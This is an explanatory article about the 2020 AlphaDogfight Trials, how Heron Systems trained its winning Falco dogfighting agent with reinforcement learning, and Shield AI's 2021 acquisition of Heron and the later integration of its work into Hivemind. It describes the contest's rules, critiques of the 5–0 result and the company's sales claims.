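# Shield AI's 2021 acquisition of Heron Systems, winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials

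## The simulated dogfight contest that Heron Systems won

Heron Systems was a small American software company that built AI programs for the US military. In August 2020 one of those programs, Falco, won a contest of simulated dogfights between computer-flown F-16 fighters, then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five fights to none. Shield AI, a San Diego company that makes military drones and the Hivemind software that flies them, bought Heron in July 2021.

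Heron was founded in 1993 and had offices in Virginia and Maryland (Edwards, 2021). Its vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* that about 30 people worked there. Shield AI was founded in 2015 and has grown a great deal since the purchase. *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* (Mathews, 2026) reported a valuation of $12.7 billion. Darcey also said that Heron had no public profile before the contest, so the contest is outsiders' main evidence of what Shield AI was buying.

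### Agents, reinforcement learning and the ACE programme

Falco was an agent, a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. It observed the position and motion of two aircraft and chose the control inputs of one of them. Heron trained Falco with reinforcement learning instead of writing rules for how it should fight. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and over many repetitions settles on a strategy that collects as much reward as it can by the end of a game. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why air combat in a simulator suits this method. The simulator runs much faster than real time, so an agent can get through many fights, and the fixed rules of the game translate easily into rewards. DeMay and colleagues work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which ran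 the contest.

The customer was DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In May 2019 it announced Air Combat Evolution, or ACE, a programme to automate close air combat and get pilots to trust the result. DARPA wanted a pilot to act as a mission commander, directing a group of uncrewed aircraft while software handled the split-second flying. The programme began with dogfights, close combat within sight of the opponent, although DARPA expected them to be rare in future wars. The launch announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), explains this choice partly by how fighter pilots are trained. They learn dogfighting soon after they learn to take off, navigate and land, because it tests both their skill and how far others can trust them. Dogfighting also suited automation because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either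 side can do. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, called it "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", but added that machines were still a long way from handling the more strategic parts of a pilot's job.

### Eight teams and three trials

Before the main programme, DARPA ran a smaller competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether an AI agent could learn this kind of combat and to attract developers from outside the usual defence contractors. It chose eight teams from a larger pool: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The trials offered no prize money and were related to ACE but not formally part of it (DARPA, 2019).

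The first trial took place at the laboratory in November 2019. The teams' agents flew a simulated F-15 against opponents that the laboratory had written, and many of the agents struggled to stay in the air. Benjamin Bell, who led Falco's development, told Aviation Week that a week before that trial Heron's own agents were "not very good at flying". The second trial, in January 2020, used a simulated F-16 and a more capable opponent from the laboratory, but pilots who watched thought the agents' flying looked a lot like the basic manoeuvres they had learned themselves.

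The final was planned for April in Las Vegas, but the pandemic delayed it until August and moved it online. The laboratory also added an event in May in which the teams' agents fought each other. Darcey thought the delay mattered to the result. He told Overt Defense that Heron was well ahead in April but then got stuck while the other leading teams caught up, and that he did not know whether Heron would have won in June or July.

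The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day each team faced five of the laboratory's agents. The agents it had built over the year varied widely in quality. "Zombie" flew straight and level like a cruise missile, while "AlphaMav0" had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. On the second day every team met every other team in matches of 20 fights, with starting positions that ranged from favourable to unfavourable. The top four teams advanced to a knockout tournament on the third day, and its winner fought the human pilot.

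### The simulator and the scoring rule

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest public description of the rules. The paper, from runner-up Lockheed Martin, describes the company's agent and the simulator in which all the agents fought. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model that computes how an aircraft responds to its controls. An agent could set the F-16's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds and was a draw if both aircraft were still flying at the end. An aircraft lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck.

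The gun had no bullets and no trigger. Each aircraft carried an invisible cone in front of its nose, with an opening angle of 2 degrees, and did damage for as long as the opponent was inside the cone at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The rate of damage depended on the distance *d* in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − *d*) / 2500, for *d* between 500 and 3,000; otherwise 0

The rate is 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second, at 1,000 feet and 500/2500, or 0.2 per second, at 2,500 feet, so one second of accurate aim at the shorter distance is worth four seconds at the longer one. The rate peaks at 1.0 at 500 feet and is zero at closer distances.

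Close shots were harder to hold, though, because a 2-degree cone is about 87 feet across at 2,500 feet but only about 35 feet across at 1,000. The rule favoured an agent that could fly in close and still point its nose precisely. It also let both aircraft score at once when they met head-on, and the published rules list no penalty for a near miss. Falco's head-on gun attack, which it learned in training without instruction from Heron, worked so well under these conditions.

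### The results of the last day

Each match in the knockout tournament consisted of 20 fights from neutral starting positions, which gave neither aircraft an advantage. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron beat Aurora 17–2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other agents over the three days.

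The final was closer than the 16–4 score suggests. Pope and colleagues report that their agent, Lockheed Martin's entry, was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange, but that Heron's agent, Falco, often came out of it with little health left. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the better position and keep it. Falco fitted the scoring rule best, which is a real achievement but a narrower one than being the best all-round dogfighter.

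The human opponent appeared only under his call sign, "Banger". He flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights, mostly with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander who analysed the fights for The War Zone counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco and none by Banger.

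Banger adapted as the contest went on. Before the fifth fight, he said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working and that he would try something else. He turned hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were circling, which got him through the early passes, and he took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible place to look for a weakness because, according to Bell, Heron's earlier agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had since trained the habit out of Falco, which followed him down, got behind him and won. Falco could not adapt in the same way, as the rules did not let agents learn during the event.

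Heron stood out for its record against the other agents rather than for beating a human. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0 in a best-of-five match.

### Objections to the 5–0 result

Pilots and researchers began to pick at the result within days, and most of the facts they pointed to are not in dispute.

The most serious objection is that the simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. A real fighter has to work these out from radar, cameras and the pilot's eyes. Venable, a former Air Force pilot, argued in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?* that this is the central task in dogfighting and that the simulator had done it for the machine. He recalled a training flight in the early 1990s against two other F-16s. A radio fault forced his opponents to coordinate on a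 frequency he could hear, and with that help he shot down both of them in all five engagements. Falco's advantage was much greater than his. At 1,000 feet, a sideways error of 20 feet in the opponent's estimated position is enough to put the centre of the target outside the scoring cone. The contest does not show how Falco would have coped with errors of that size.

The combat was also much simpler than a real dogfight, with one opponent, guns and no missiles. The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) adds that the agent's job was easier because it had no trigger to pull, and Bell agreed that this spared Heron from having to teach Falco when to fire. The same article suggests that a second opponent or an uneven start would probably have changed the outcome. Nobody tested the claim about a second opponent. The second day did include uneven starts,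 and Heron still entered the knockout stage in first place, but it was flying against other agents rather than a pilot.

Fighting in a headset instead of a real cockpit may have both hurt and helped Banger. He lacked the noise, sense of acceleration and field of view that pilots rely on, and fighter pilots do not normally practise dogfighting in simulators. But he also avoided the physical strain. In the fifth and last fight, both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander in The War Zone had once endured that for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and went home afterwards to take a nap.

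Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire at angles of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is a shot from dead ahead. The agents routinely broke both limits, and Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Banger had spent his career learning to avoid such risks, and a former F-16 pilot quoted by The Aviationist noticed that he passed up head-on shots even when he had them. The rules exist to prevent accidents, but they also have a purpose in combat, since a pilot who destroys an opponent at very short range may fly into the wreckage. The agents didn't face that risk because the simulated fight ended with the kill. The risk would not be worth taking in a crewed fighter but might be acceptable in a cheap drone, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the fighter pilot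 who managed ACE for DARPA, considered the rule-breaking useful because it explored tactics that people reject as too risky.

Heron's tournament wins over seven other teams are better evidence of its engineering than the 5–0 score. The headset and the training habits can explain part of that score, but the other teams' agents had the same data as Heron's and no habits to unlearn. The tournament results are still subject to the simulator's limits. Javorsek warned, in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), that the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered.

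Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, went further and called the event "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, thought this was an oversimplification. He agreed that the contest did not show that algorithms were ready to take over the cockpit, but he expected it to prompt useful research.

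Asked about people who thought Falco had a great advantage, Darcey told Overt Defense that it "absolutely" had, and that Heron had known in advance about the perfect information. He said the point was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously, and denied that Heron was trying to replace the crewed fighter. DeMay and colleagues at the laboratory also list perfect information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". They write that the goal is to put AI alongside pilots, and that the trials are one way to build pilots' confidence in it. They still conclude that agents could surpass human experts, which is true of this game but has to be read with its rules in mind.

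DARPA's own wording varied. Its *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek on success "in this limited environment". Seven months later Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, told a defence industry conference that the competition proved AI better than humans in "aspects of air combat", which is fair. His slides also treated it as beyond debate that pilots without AI assistance will lose to opponents who have it, but a guns-only contest in a simulator cannot establish that. He was more cautious about timing, saying on the day of Falco's win that even a perfect, finished system would need about ten years to get into a combat jet such as the F-16.

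## How Heron trained its agent

Most public knowledge of Falco's training comes from interviews that Darcey and Bell gave in August and September 2020. Bell said Heron planned to publish details of its method later that year, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*, but no such paper seems to have appeared. Heron did release adeptRL, a general reinforcement learning toolkit. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links it with Atari games and StarCraft II rather than air combat, and dates its last change to August 2021, a month after the sale. The purchase announcement, carried in Intelligence Community News' *Shield AI acquires Heron Systems*, called Heron's training framework "proprietary". Outsiders therefore can't check Darcey and Bell's account against code or training records.

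### Aircraft handling and the change of algorithm

Heron taught its agents to handle the aircraft precisely before it taught them to fight. Darcey compared an agent trained in the opposite order to a basketball player who wants to drive to the basket but lacks the body control to finish. He told Overt Defense that he would rather start with agents that could execute every opportunity and then teach them to recognise opportunities.

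The team prioritized smooth control. Falco changed its controls about 10 times a second, although the simulator allowed 50 and Bell thought many rivals used all 50. He told Aviation Week that at the slower rate, the agent had to plan its path for the next three seconds to keep an opponent inside the scoring cone. He believed this steadiness won many of the exchanges with Lockheed Martin, whose agent's nose kept slipping off target for fractions of a second.

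Heron's first learning algorithm was soft actor-critic. It trains an "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates how much reward will follow from them. "Soft" refers to a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring. The algorithm also stores experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs fewer simulated fights.

Heron's agents improved with this method, then plateaued. After many experiments, the team blamed the algorithm. In February or March 2020, after the second trial, it switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO) and more or less restarted the training.

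Darcey said the results proved the diagnosis correct. They may have, but Heron also restarted with months of knowledge about what worked, and Lockheed Martin used soft actor-critic to the end and finished second. Greco (2026), whose thesis compares the two algorithms for air combat, warns that confounding factors often make the conclusions of such comparisons ambiguous.

### How PPO works

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, here a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. PPO runs a batch of simulated fights with the current policy and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then adjusts the network to make those actions more likely and repeats with new fights.

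It would be efficient to adjust the network several times on each batch. With the simplest methods, however, this often changes the policy so much that it destroys what the agent has learned, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, explain. Their remedy was to train the network to maximise this quantity:

L(θ) = average over *t* of min[ r_t(θ) · A_t , clip(r_t(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t ]

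where r_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

- θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network, and *t* for one time step in the batch.
- s_t is the situation at that step, and a_t is the action that the agent took.
- π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability of that action under the adjusted policy, and π_old(a_t | s_t) is its probability under the policy that flew the batch. Their ratio, r_t(θ), starts at 1.
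- A_t is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent could expect on average from that situation.
- ε is a small number, typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range, and min takes the smaller of the two products.

Suppose the old policy rolled left 10% of the time in some situation, and that this worked well, with an advantage of 1. Raising the probability to 12% raises the ratio, and so the product, to 1.2. At 20%, the clipped product is still 1.2, so going past 12% gains nothing more from this batch. If rolling left worked badly, with an advantage of −1, lowering the probability below 8% gains nothing more. But if an update raises the probability to 15%, the minimum is the unclipped value of −1.5, so the full penalty applies.

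Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any limit, it was −0.39, because training on one task made the policy much worse than random. Clipping removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't forbid one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy.

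### The reward and the league

An agent scored in the contest's simulator only by doing damage. An untrained agent might never point its aircraft's nose accurately enough to score, and would then have nothing to learn from. Developers often address this problem with reward shaping, which means adding smaller, more frequent rewards for behaviour they think is useful. DeMay and colleagues warn that this can encourage unintended behaviour, and that it limits an agent's ability to find the best strategy because the developer has specified part of the answer.

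Heron used only light reward shaping. Darcey said the reward was based on the angle between Falco's nose and the target, the distance to the target, and "some other things built off of that". Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the agent put equal weight on damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, so it would take a head-on pass with a 51% chance of a kill.

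If a kill counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, a 51% chance of winning and a 49% chance of losing are worth 0.02 on average, slightly more than a draw. If a loss counted three times as much as a kill, the agent would need a more than 75% chance of winning for fighting to be worth more than a draw. Bell said Heron could adjust the agent to give more weight to its own safety, which would make it a more acceptable partner for pilots.

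The agents trained against each other in a league. Darcey compared it to the league that DeepMind, Google's AI company, used to train AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In plain self-play, an agent practises against copies of itself, and it can forget how to beat earlier versions as it learns to beat the latest one. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better.

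One remedy is to keep old versions of the agent as opponents. The Johns Hopkins laboratory did this for its own contest agents, and matched the agent in training against the stronger versions more often. DeepMind found that even a mixture of all previous strategies was not enough for StarCraft, so it added "exploiter" agents, which focused on exposing the main agent's weaknesses instead of trying to beat everyone.

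Heron's league had 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Bell said this variety made Falco robust against any opponent. That is a plausible reason for Falco's record against seven unfamiliar teams, but Heron has not said whether it used exploiters or how much the league helped. Unlike AlphaStar, which started by imitating human games, Falco learned only by reinforcement. Bell counted this among Heron's advantages in a public question session covered by Aviation Today (2020). DeepMind thought its agent had almost no chance of finding good strategies without human examples, but StarCraft offers vastly more possible actions than an F-16's four controls.

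### How much experience Falco had

Heron said it trained the final agent for about five weeks and 4 billion steps. Darcey thought each step was 0.1 seconds of simulated time, which matches Bell's figure of 10 control changes a second. At that length, 4 billion steps would total about 12.7 years, but Darcey also said the agent had 31 years of flight training, and Aviation Week reported 30 years.

Thirty-one years would take about 9.8 billion steps of 0.1 seconds, or 4 billion steps of about a quarter of a second. Aviation Week wrote "at least 4 billion", so the full total may have been higher, but no source settles the discrepancy. Even 4 billion steps of 0.1 seconds would be about 111,000 hours, compared with the roughly 2,000 hours Banger had in the real aircraft.

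Some reports counted the steps as fights. *AI Versus Ace* credits Falco with 4 billion dogfights and roughly 12 years of experience, which would make each dogfight a tenth of a second long. Behr writes of "over 4 billion simulations" in *AI Pilot Defeats Human in DARPA Fighter Combat Simulation*. A fight that lasts the contest's limit of 300 seconds has 3,000 steps, so 4 billion steps are about 1.3 million full-length fights, or more if many ended early.

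### Where the head-on gun attack came from

Heron did not program the head-on gun attack, and Darcey was not certain how it arose. He thought that as the agents in the league got better at conventional dogfighting, they struggled to get behind one another and hold their aim, so more and more fights ended in draws. In his account, some agents then found that they could win by shooting as the two aircraft first came together, and by creating more head-on passes if the first one failed. Heron kept these agents because they had the highest win rates.

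Heron's reward probably contributed to its agent's head-on attacks, because the agent earned reward for pointing at a nearby target whichever way the target was facing. Lockheed Martin's experience supports this explanation. Two of its policies had a reward that ignored the opponent's orientation, and Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. The contest's damage rule also made head-on attacks advantageous.

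Falco had also kept its conventional dogfighting skills. Darcey pointed to fights in which Lockheed Martin's agent or Banger avoided the head-on pass, and Falco circled, got behind its opponent and fired.

### Lockheed Martin's more structured agent

Lockheed Martin divided the flying among three policies. One maneuvered toward the "control zone", the area behind an opponent where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. An aggressive shooter looked for the most damaging shots at close range, and a conservative shooter valued shots equally at all scoring distances and put more weight on avoiding hits. The three policies set the controls 50 times a second, and a fourth network, the selector, chose 10 times a second which of them should fly.

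The rewards were much more detailed than Heron's. For example, the control-zone policy was rewarded for closing on the opponent from behind and penalized for flying too low or overshooting. Fighter pilots advised on this reward, and experts watched recorded fights to help the team revise the rewards for all three policies. Training took up to a month for each policy and up to a week for the selector, on rented Amazon servers. Heron used its own servers with commercially available Nvidia processors.

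Darcey credited Heron's win to learning everything, from the controls to the tactics, in one system. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that he contrasted this with rivals' use of hand-written expert systems or hierarchies. The final against Lockheed Martin's hierarchical agent doesn't show whether he was right, because the two agents also differed in algorithm, reward, control rate and training opponents. In Lockheed Martin's own tests, the selector that chose among its agent's three policies did at least as well against every opponent as the best of those policies did alone, so the hierarchy helped.

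Pope and colleagues suspect a more specific mistake, which was giving both aircraft ten times the normal health while training the two shooters. The team did this because fights often ended soon after the first hit, which left few examples of aircraft exchanging fire. An agent with that much health can safely give up a shot now for a better position later. That would explain why Lockheed Martin's agent shot from farther away than Falco in the final and broke off at close range.

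The agent also couldn't see its opponent's health. It earned reward for hits, but none of that reward scaled with the opponent's health, and the team believes this taught it to give up fights it had nearly won. Both explanations fit the fights well, although the team reports no rerun to test either. The paper also argues that the agent's caution could suit a wingman in real combat, where survival matters and head-on attacks may not be feasible.

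### From the simulator towards real aircraft

Lockheed Martin found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose the identical fight on another with a different type of graphics chip. Given the same inputs, the network's outputs on the two computers differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times a second, so these differences accumulated until the aircraft was flying a different path.

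Pope and colleagues think the chips round numbers differently, but they did not confirm the cause. They cut the network's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two, which removes most differences of that size. The cuts seem to have reduced performance only slightly. In 300 test fights, one version's margin of wins over losses fell from 111 to 98 when the team cut only the selector's values, but two later versions with the cuts throughout reached 116 and 134. The problem matters for deployment because an agent may behave differently on an aircraft's computer than it did in tests on a developer's computer.

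A more basic limitation was that Falco could not take input from anyone. DARPA wanted software that could work under a pilot's command, but Falco had learned only to fight alone. Darcey expected it to do badly in a two-against-two fight, because it would fly as if its wingman would make the same head-on passes, which a human would not do. He thought that imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of people, could help it predict human behaviour. It would also need a way to exchange information and orders without overloading the pilot. He recalled that people who had played the video game Dota 2 alongside OpenAI's agent felt they were solving a puzzle, because they had to work out what it needed them to do.

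Heron planned to start real flights with cheap delta-wing drones, two or three feet across, "because we are going to crash them". Each drone would receive the position of a virtual opponent, so the agent would have the same information as in the simulator and need no radar. Heron first wanted to see whether the agent could keep control of a real aircraft. It would then make the information more realistic, find out where the agent failed and improve the agent. Its developers expected trouble from wind and complex control systems, according to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*. For real combat, they wanted to use radar and the aircraft's other sensors rather than have the agent interpret camera images, which would take more computing power.

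## The purchase and the move into Shield AI's Hivemind software

Four days after Falco's win, Darcey told Host that Heron wanted a bigger part in Skyborg, an Air Force project to develop autonomous drones cheap enough to lose in combat. Heron had only a minor subcontract on the project through the Johns Hopkins laboratory. Eleven months later, Heron had a buyer, Shield AI, which made drones and already had software flying them.

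### The terms of the deal

Shield AI announced on 22 July 2021 that it had acquired Heron. Heron's founders sold the company for an undisclosed price, according to Selinger (2021). Heron had about 40 employees by then, up from about 30 at the time of the contest, and Shield AI had more than 200. Heron continued as a wholly owned division with Darcey as its general manager.

The sale may not have closed that day. Overt Defense's *AlphaDogfight Trial Winner Heron Systems Acquired By Shield AI* reports the signing of a "definitive purchase agreement", which often comes before completion. Washington Technology's *Shield AI acquires firm that beat a human pilot* also treats the closing as still to come. However, Shield AI's own wording implies a finished deal, and its co-founder Brandon Tseng later dated the purchase to 2021, so any gap lasted months at most.

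### What each company wanted

Shield AI wanted its software to fly every kind of military aircraft, including fighters. Tseng said in The War Zone's sponsored interview *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng* (2024) that in 2019 the company was weighing whether to build or buy the technology for fighters. He said it was following the AlphaDogfight Trials, and when it talked to Heron, it found "very little overlap" between what the two companies had built.

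His brother Ryan, then the chief executive, has called the company's plan "climbing the aviation food chain", according to Cushman's *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*. The company began with small quadcopters, then bought Martin UAV, maker of the larger, vertical-takeoff V-BAT drone, and Heron, which had applied reinforcement learning to jets.

The purchase announcement praised both Falco, Heron's fighter agent, and Heron's framework for training many agents together. The framework was probably more valuable, because Falco could only fly a simulated F-16 against a single opponent, while a good training framework could produce agents for other aircraft and tasks.

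Heron joined Shield AI for its scale and access to real aircraft. In Shield AI's press release, Darcey said the larger company would help Heron put its agent on a next-generation fighter and on drones sooner. He also said Shield AI was the only company with an operational AI pilot that worked without GPS or communications, and that the company had proved this in combat.

### How the sales claims hold up

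Independent reporting supports part of Darcey's claim. Overt Defense reported that US special operations forces had used Shield AI's Nova quadcopter in the Middle East since the winter of 2018 to scout buildings before soldiers went in. This was operational use, but flying a small drone through rooms is little evidence of an ability to fly a jet. It is harder to check whether Shield AI was the only such company, because militaries do not disclose everything they use.

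Ryan Tseng called Heron's agent the most advanced AI pilot for fighter aircraft in the United States. The only public evidence for his claim is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which compared eight teams in one simulator with unusual rules.

He also said that China was "already showing comparable results", and the announcement claimed that a Chinese AI pilot could defeat China's best pilots. Overt Defense traced the claim to media run by the Chinese military, which had reported that the country's air force was training against AI pilots in simulators. Washington Technology attributed the claim to Shield AI and specified that the dogfights were simulated. Neither report includes scores, the rules of the fights or the information that the Chinese agent received. Both countries' results came from simulators, but without these details there is no basis for ranking them.

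In the 2024 interview, Brandon Tseng made the bolder claim that Shield AI's fighter pilot software wins 99.9% of its engagements. He did not say against whom, under what rules, or whether in simulation or in the air. The figure means very little without those details, because Falco's own results varied with the opponent.

### Hivemind before the purchase

In 2021 Hivemind was software for flying drones where GPS and radio links might fail. It let the Nova drone explore a building, map it and look for threats without a remote pilot. Ryan Tseng saw flying indoors as practice for larger aircraft because concrete walls block signals much as an enemy's jamming would. Liang (2021), in *Shield AI buys Heron Systems*, listed the Air Force and US Special Operations Command among Shield AI's customers.

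Shield AI divides the onboard software into perception, cognition and action. Perception combines sensor readings into an estimate of the aircraft's location and a map of its surroundings. Cognition uses both to choose what to do next, given the mission and the need to stay safe. Action turns that choice into movements of the aircraft. The cycle runs hundreds of times per second, according to *Delivering Hivemind* (Burtness, 2023).

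According to Burtness, a Shield AI employee, Hivemind also includes an interface through which people set and change the aircraft's goals, and a set of testing tools. Engineers first write down what a new capability must achieve, then build automatic checks for it and run the same checks in simulation, in the laboratory and in flight. This makes it easier to see where an aircraft behaves differently from its simulation, a problem Heron had not yet faced with Falco.

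These descriptions date from after the purchase, so they may include some of Heron's influence. But Brandon Tseng says the basic architecture was in place from the start.

Hivemind was also still far from flying fighter jets. In August 2022, a year after the purchase, Shield AI's *Hivemind for Operational, Read-and-React Swarming* (2022) reported that the company had run Hivemind on the V-BAT in simulation. Heron's agent gave Shield AI a way to work on jets without first completing every intermediate step.

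### Where a learned combat policy fits

Falco was a single learned system that mapped the positions of two aircraft directly to control movements. Hivemind has many parts, only some of which are learned. Brandon Tseng places dogfighting within cognition, alongside other missions such as clearing a building or finding air defence radars.

To fit Heron's approach into real aircraft, Shield AI "split up" the agent into blocks that engineers can rearrange, Darcey explained in Easley's (2024) *Inside the AI-Enabled Pilot that Flew Air Force Secretary Kendall*. Five blocks might be enough for a dogfight, but an aircraft that also had to meet a tanker, refuel and fly home might need dozens. Darcey said the difficulty lies in handing over from one block to another.

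This is a change from 2020, when Darcey credited Heron's win to learning everything in one system. He may still be right about the contest, where the agent had only one job. An aircraft on a mission has many, and there is no reason to expect a network that has learned only to fight to be good at the others. Darcey told Easley that the dogfighting agent was not necessarily built even to fly from one point to another.

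Suppose an uncrewed jet is patrolling an area and meets an enemy aircraft. In a system of this kind, ordinary route planning would take the jet to the area. Perception software would estimate the enemy's position and speed, which Falco had received directly from the contest's simulator. Mission software would decide whether to engage, within limits set by a human commander. If it decided to engage, the combat policy would take over the manoeuvring and hand control back when the fight ended.

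In *Resilient Shield*, Logan (2025) describes a separate software layer that Shield AI began to develop in autumn 2024 to guard against dangerous commands. It sits between Hivemind and the flight control software, monitors the commands that pass through and intervenes if the aircraft is about to hit the ground or another aircraft. Engineers call this runtime assurance. With it, they don't have to prove that a learned policy will never make a mistake, as long as the simpler software around it reliably catches the dangerous ones.

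The tests Logan reports used small aircraft. In August 2025, Hivemind was flying a remote-controlled plane and planned a path into simulated terrain, but the safety layer prevented the impact. In November, the layer used a climbing left turn to steer another small aircraft between terrain on one side and traffic on the other. Dogfighting is harder because a good agent deliberately flies close to the ground and to its opponent. The layer would have to step in early enough to prevent a collision, but not so early that it ruins the attack.

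Shield AI still gives learned models a limited role. Schaefer (2026), in *Autonomy at the Speed of the Mission*, writes that they supplement conventional software, while flight-critical control stays in "bounded, validated software". The models do not retrain themselves during a mission, and new versions must pass tests before they fly. Schaefer, who runs the Hivemind Enterprise business, is mainly describing models that interpret sensor data and suggest where to look, so his account may not fully apply to a dogfighting agent.

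### Heron's contract with DARPA

Heron had its own contract under the ACE programme before the sale. DARPA (2020) announced in November of that year that it had awarded contracts to Heron, Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and PhysicsAI to develop combat agents. The five were to progress from one-against-one fights to two-against-one and two-against-two fights. They would test their agents first in simulation, then on small uncrewed aircraft and, in 2023, on full-size aircraft.

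No public document seems to record a formal transfer of Heron's contract to Shield AI. A transfer may not have been necessary, because if Shield AI bought Heron's shares and kept it as a separate company, the contract could have stayed with Heron. Easley reports that Shield AI continued the work with DARPA after the purchase and took the technology to live aircraft. The purchase therefore gave Shield AI a way into ACE that it would otherwise have had to win itself. The AlphaDogfight result had helped Heron enter the program.

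### What became of Heron's people, tools and agent

The people are the easiest part of the move to trace. Brett Darcey had spent 17 years at Heron, where he started as a software developer. His Shield AI biography, *Brett Darcey*, lists his later post as executive vice president of product and program, responsible for putting AI on real systems, including crewed aircraft and the largest class of drones. His seniority suggests that Shield AI wanted Heron's leadership to shape its products.

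Brandon Tseng told The War Zone that after the purchase, work began on integrating Heron's capabilities into Shield AI's design tools, infrastructure and "pipelines", the automated steps that take software from development to testing. He also said that getting onto the F-16 took three years of effort. The first flights were in 2022, less than a year and a half after the purchase, so he was probably counting some of Heron's earlier work.

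Shield AI's later training methods look a lot like Heron's. *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's 2025 account of its work on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly, describes agents that learn by reinforcement in a league of increasingly capable opponents, completing millions of simulated dogfights a day. Fighter pilots help set the training objectives, a bigger role for human advice than Darcey described for Falco. The account doesn't mention Heron, and leagues are common enough that the resemblance alone would prove little. Together with Tseng's statement, though, the resemblance makes a good case that Heron's framework survived in some form.

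The best evidence about the agent itself comes from Easley, who calls the one Shield AI flew on the X-62A in May 2024 "a direct descendant" of Falco, Heron's contest winner. Easley had interviewed Darcey, who was in a position to know. But Easley doesn't specify whether the later agent shares Falco's code, its trained network or only the method used to develop it.

Falco's trained network is the least likely to have survived intact. Heron had trained it with a gun that had no trigger, perfect information and a reward that encouraged head-on attacks, none of which suited a real aircraft. Shield AI had also divided the agent into blocks. Some of Heron's code may well remain in use, since engineers rarely rewrite a working training system from scratch, but that is an inference.

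Shield AI's publicity obscures Heron's role. In a 2024 press release, the company said that "its AI Pilot" had won the AlphaDogfight contest and identified that pilot as Hivemind. Hivemind did not take part, and Shield AI did not own Heron when Heron won. The timeline on Shield AI's *Hivemind* page goes from the first combat use in 2018 to the first AI-piloted F-16 in 2022 without mentioning Heron or the contest.

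### Hivemind in 2026

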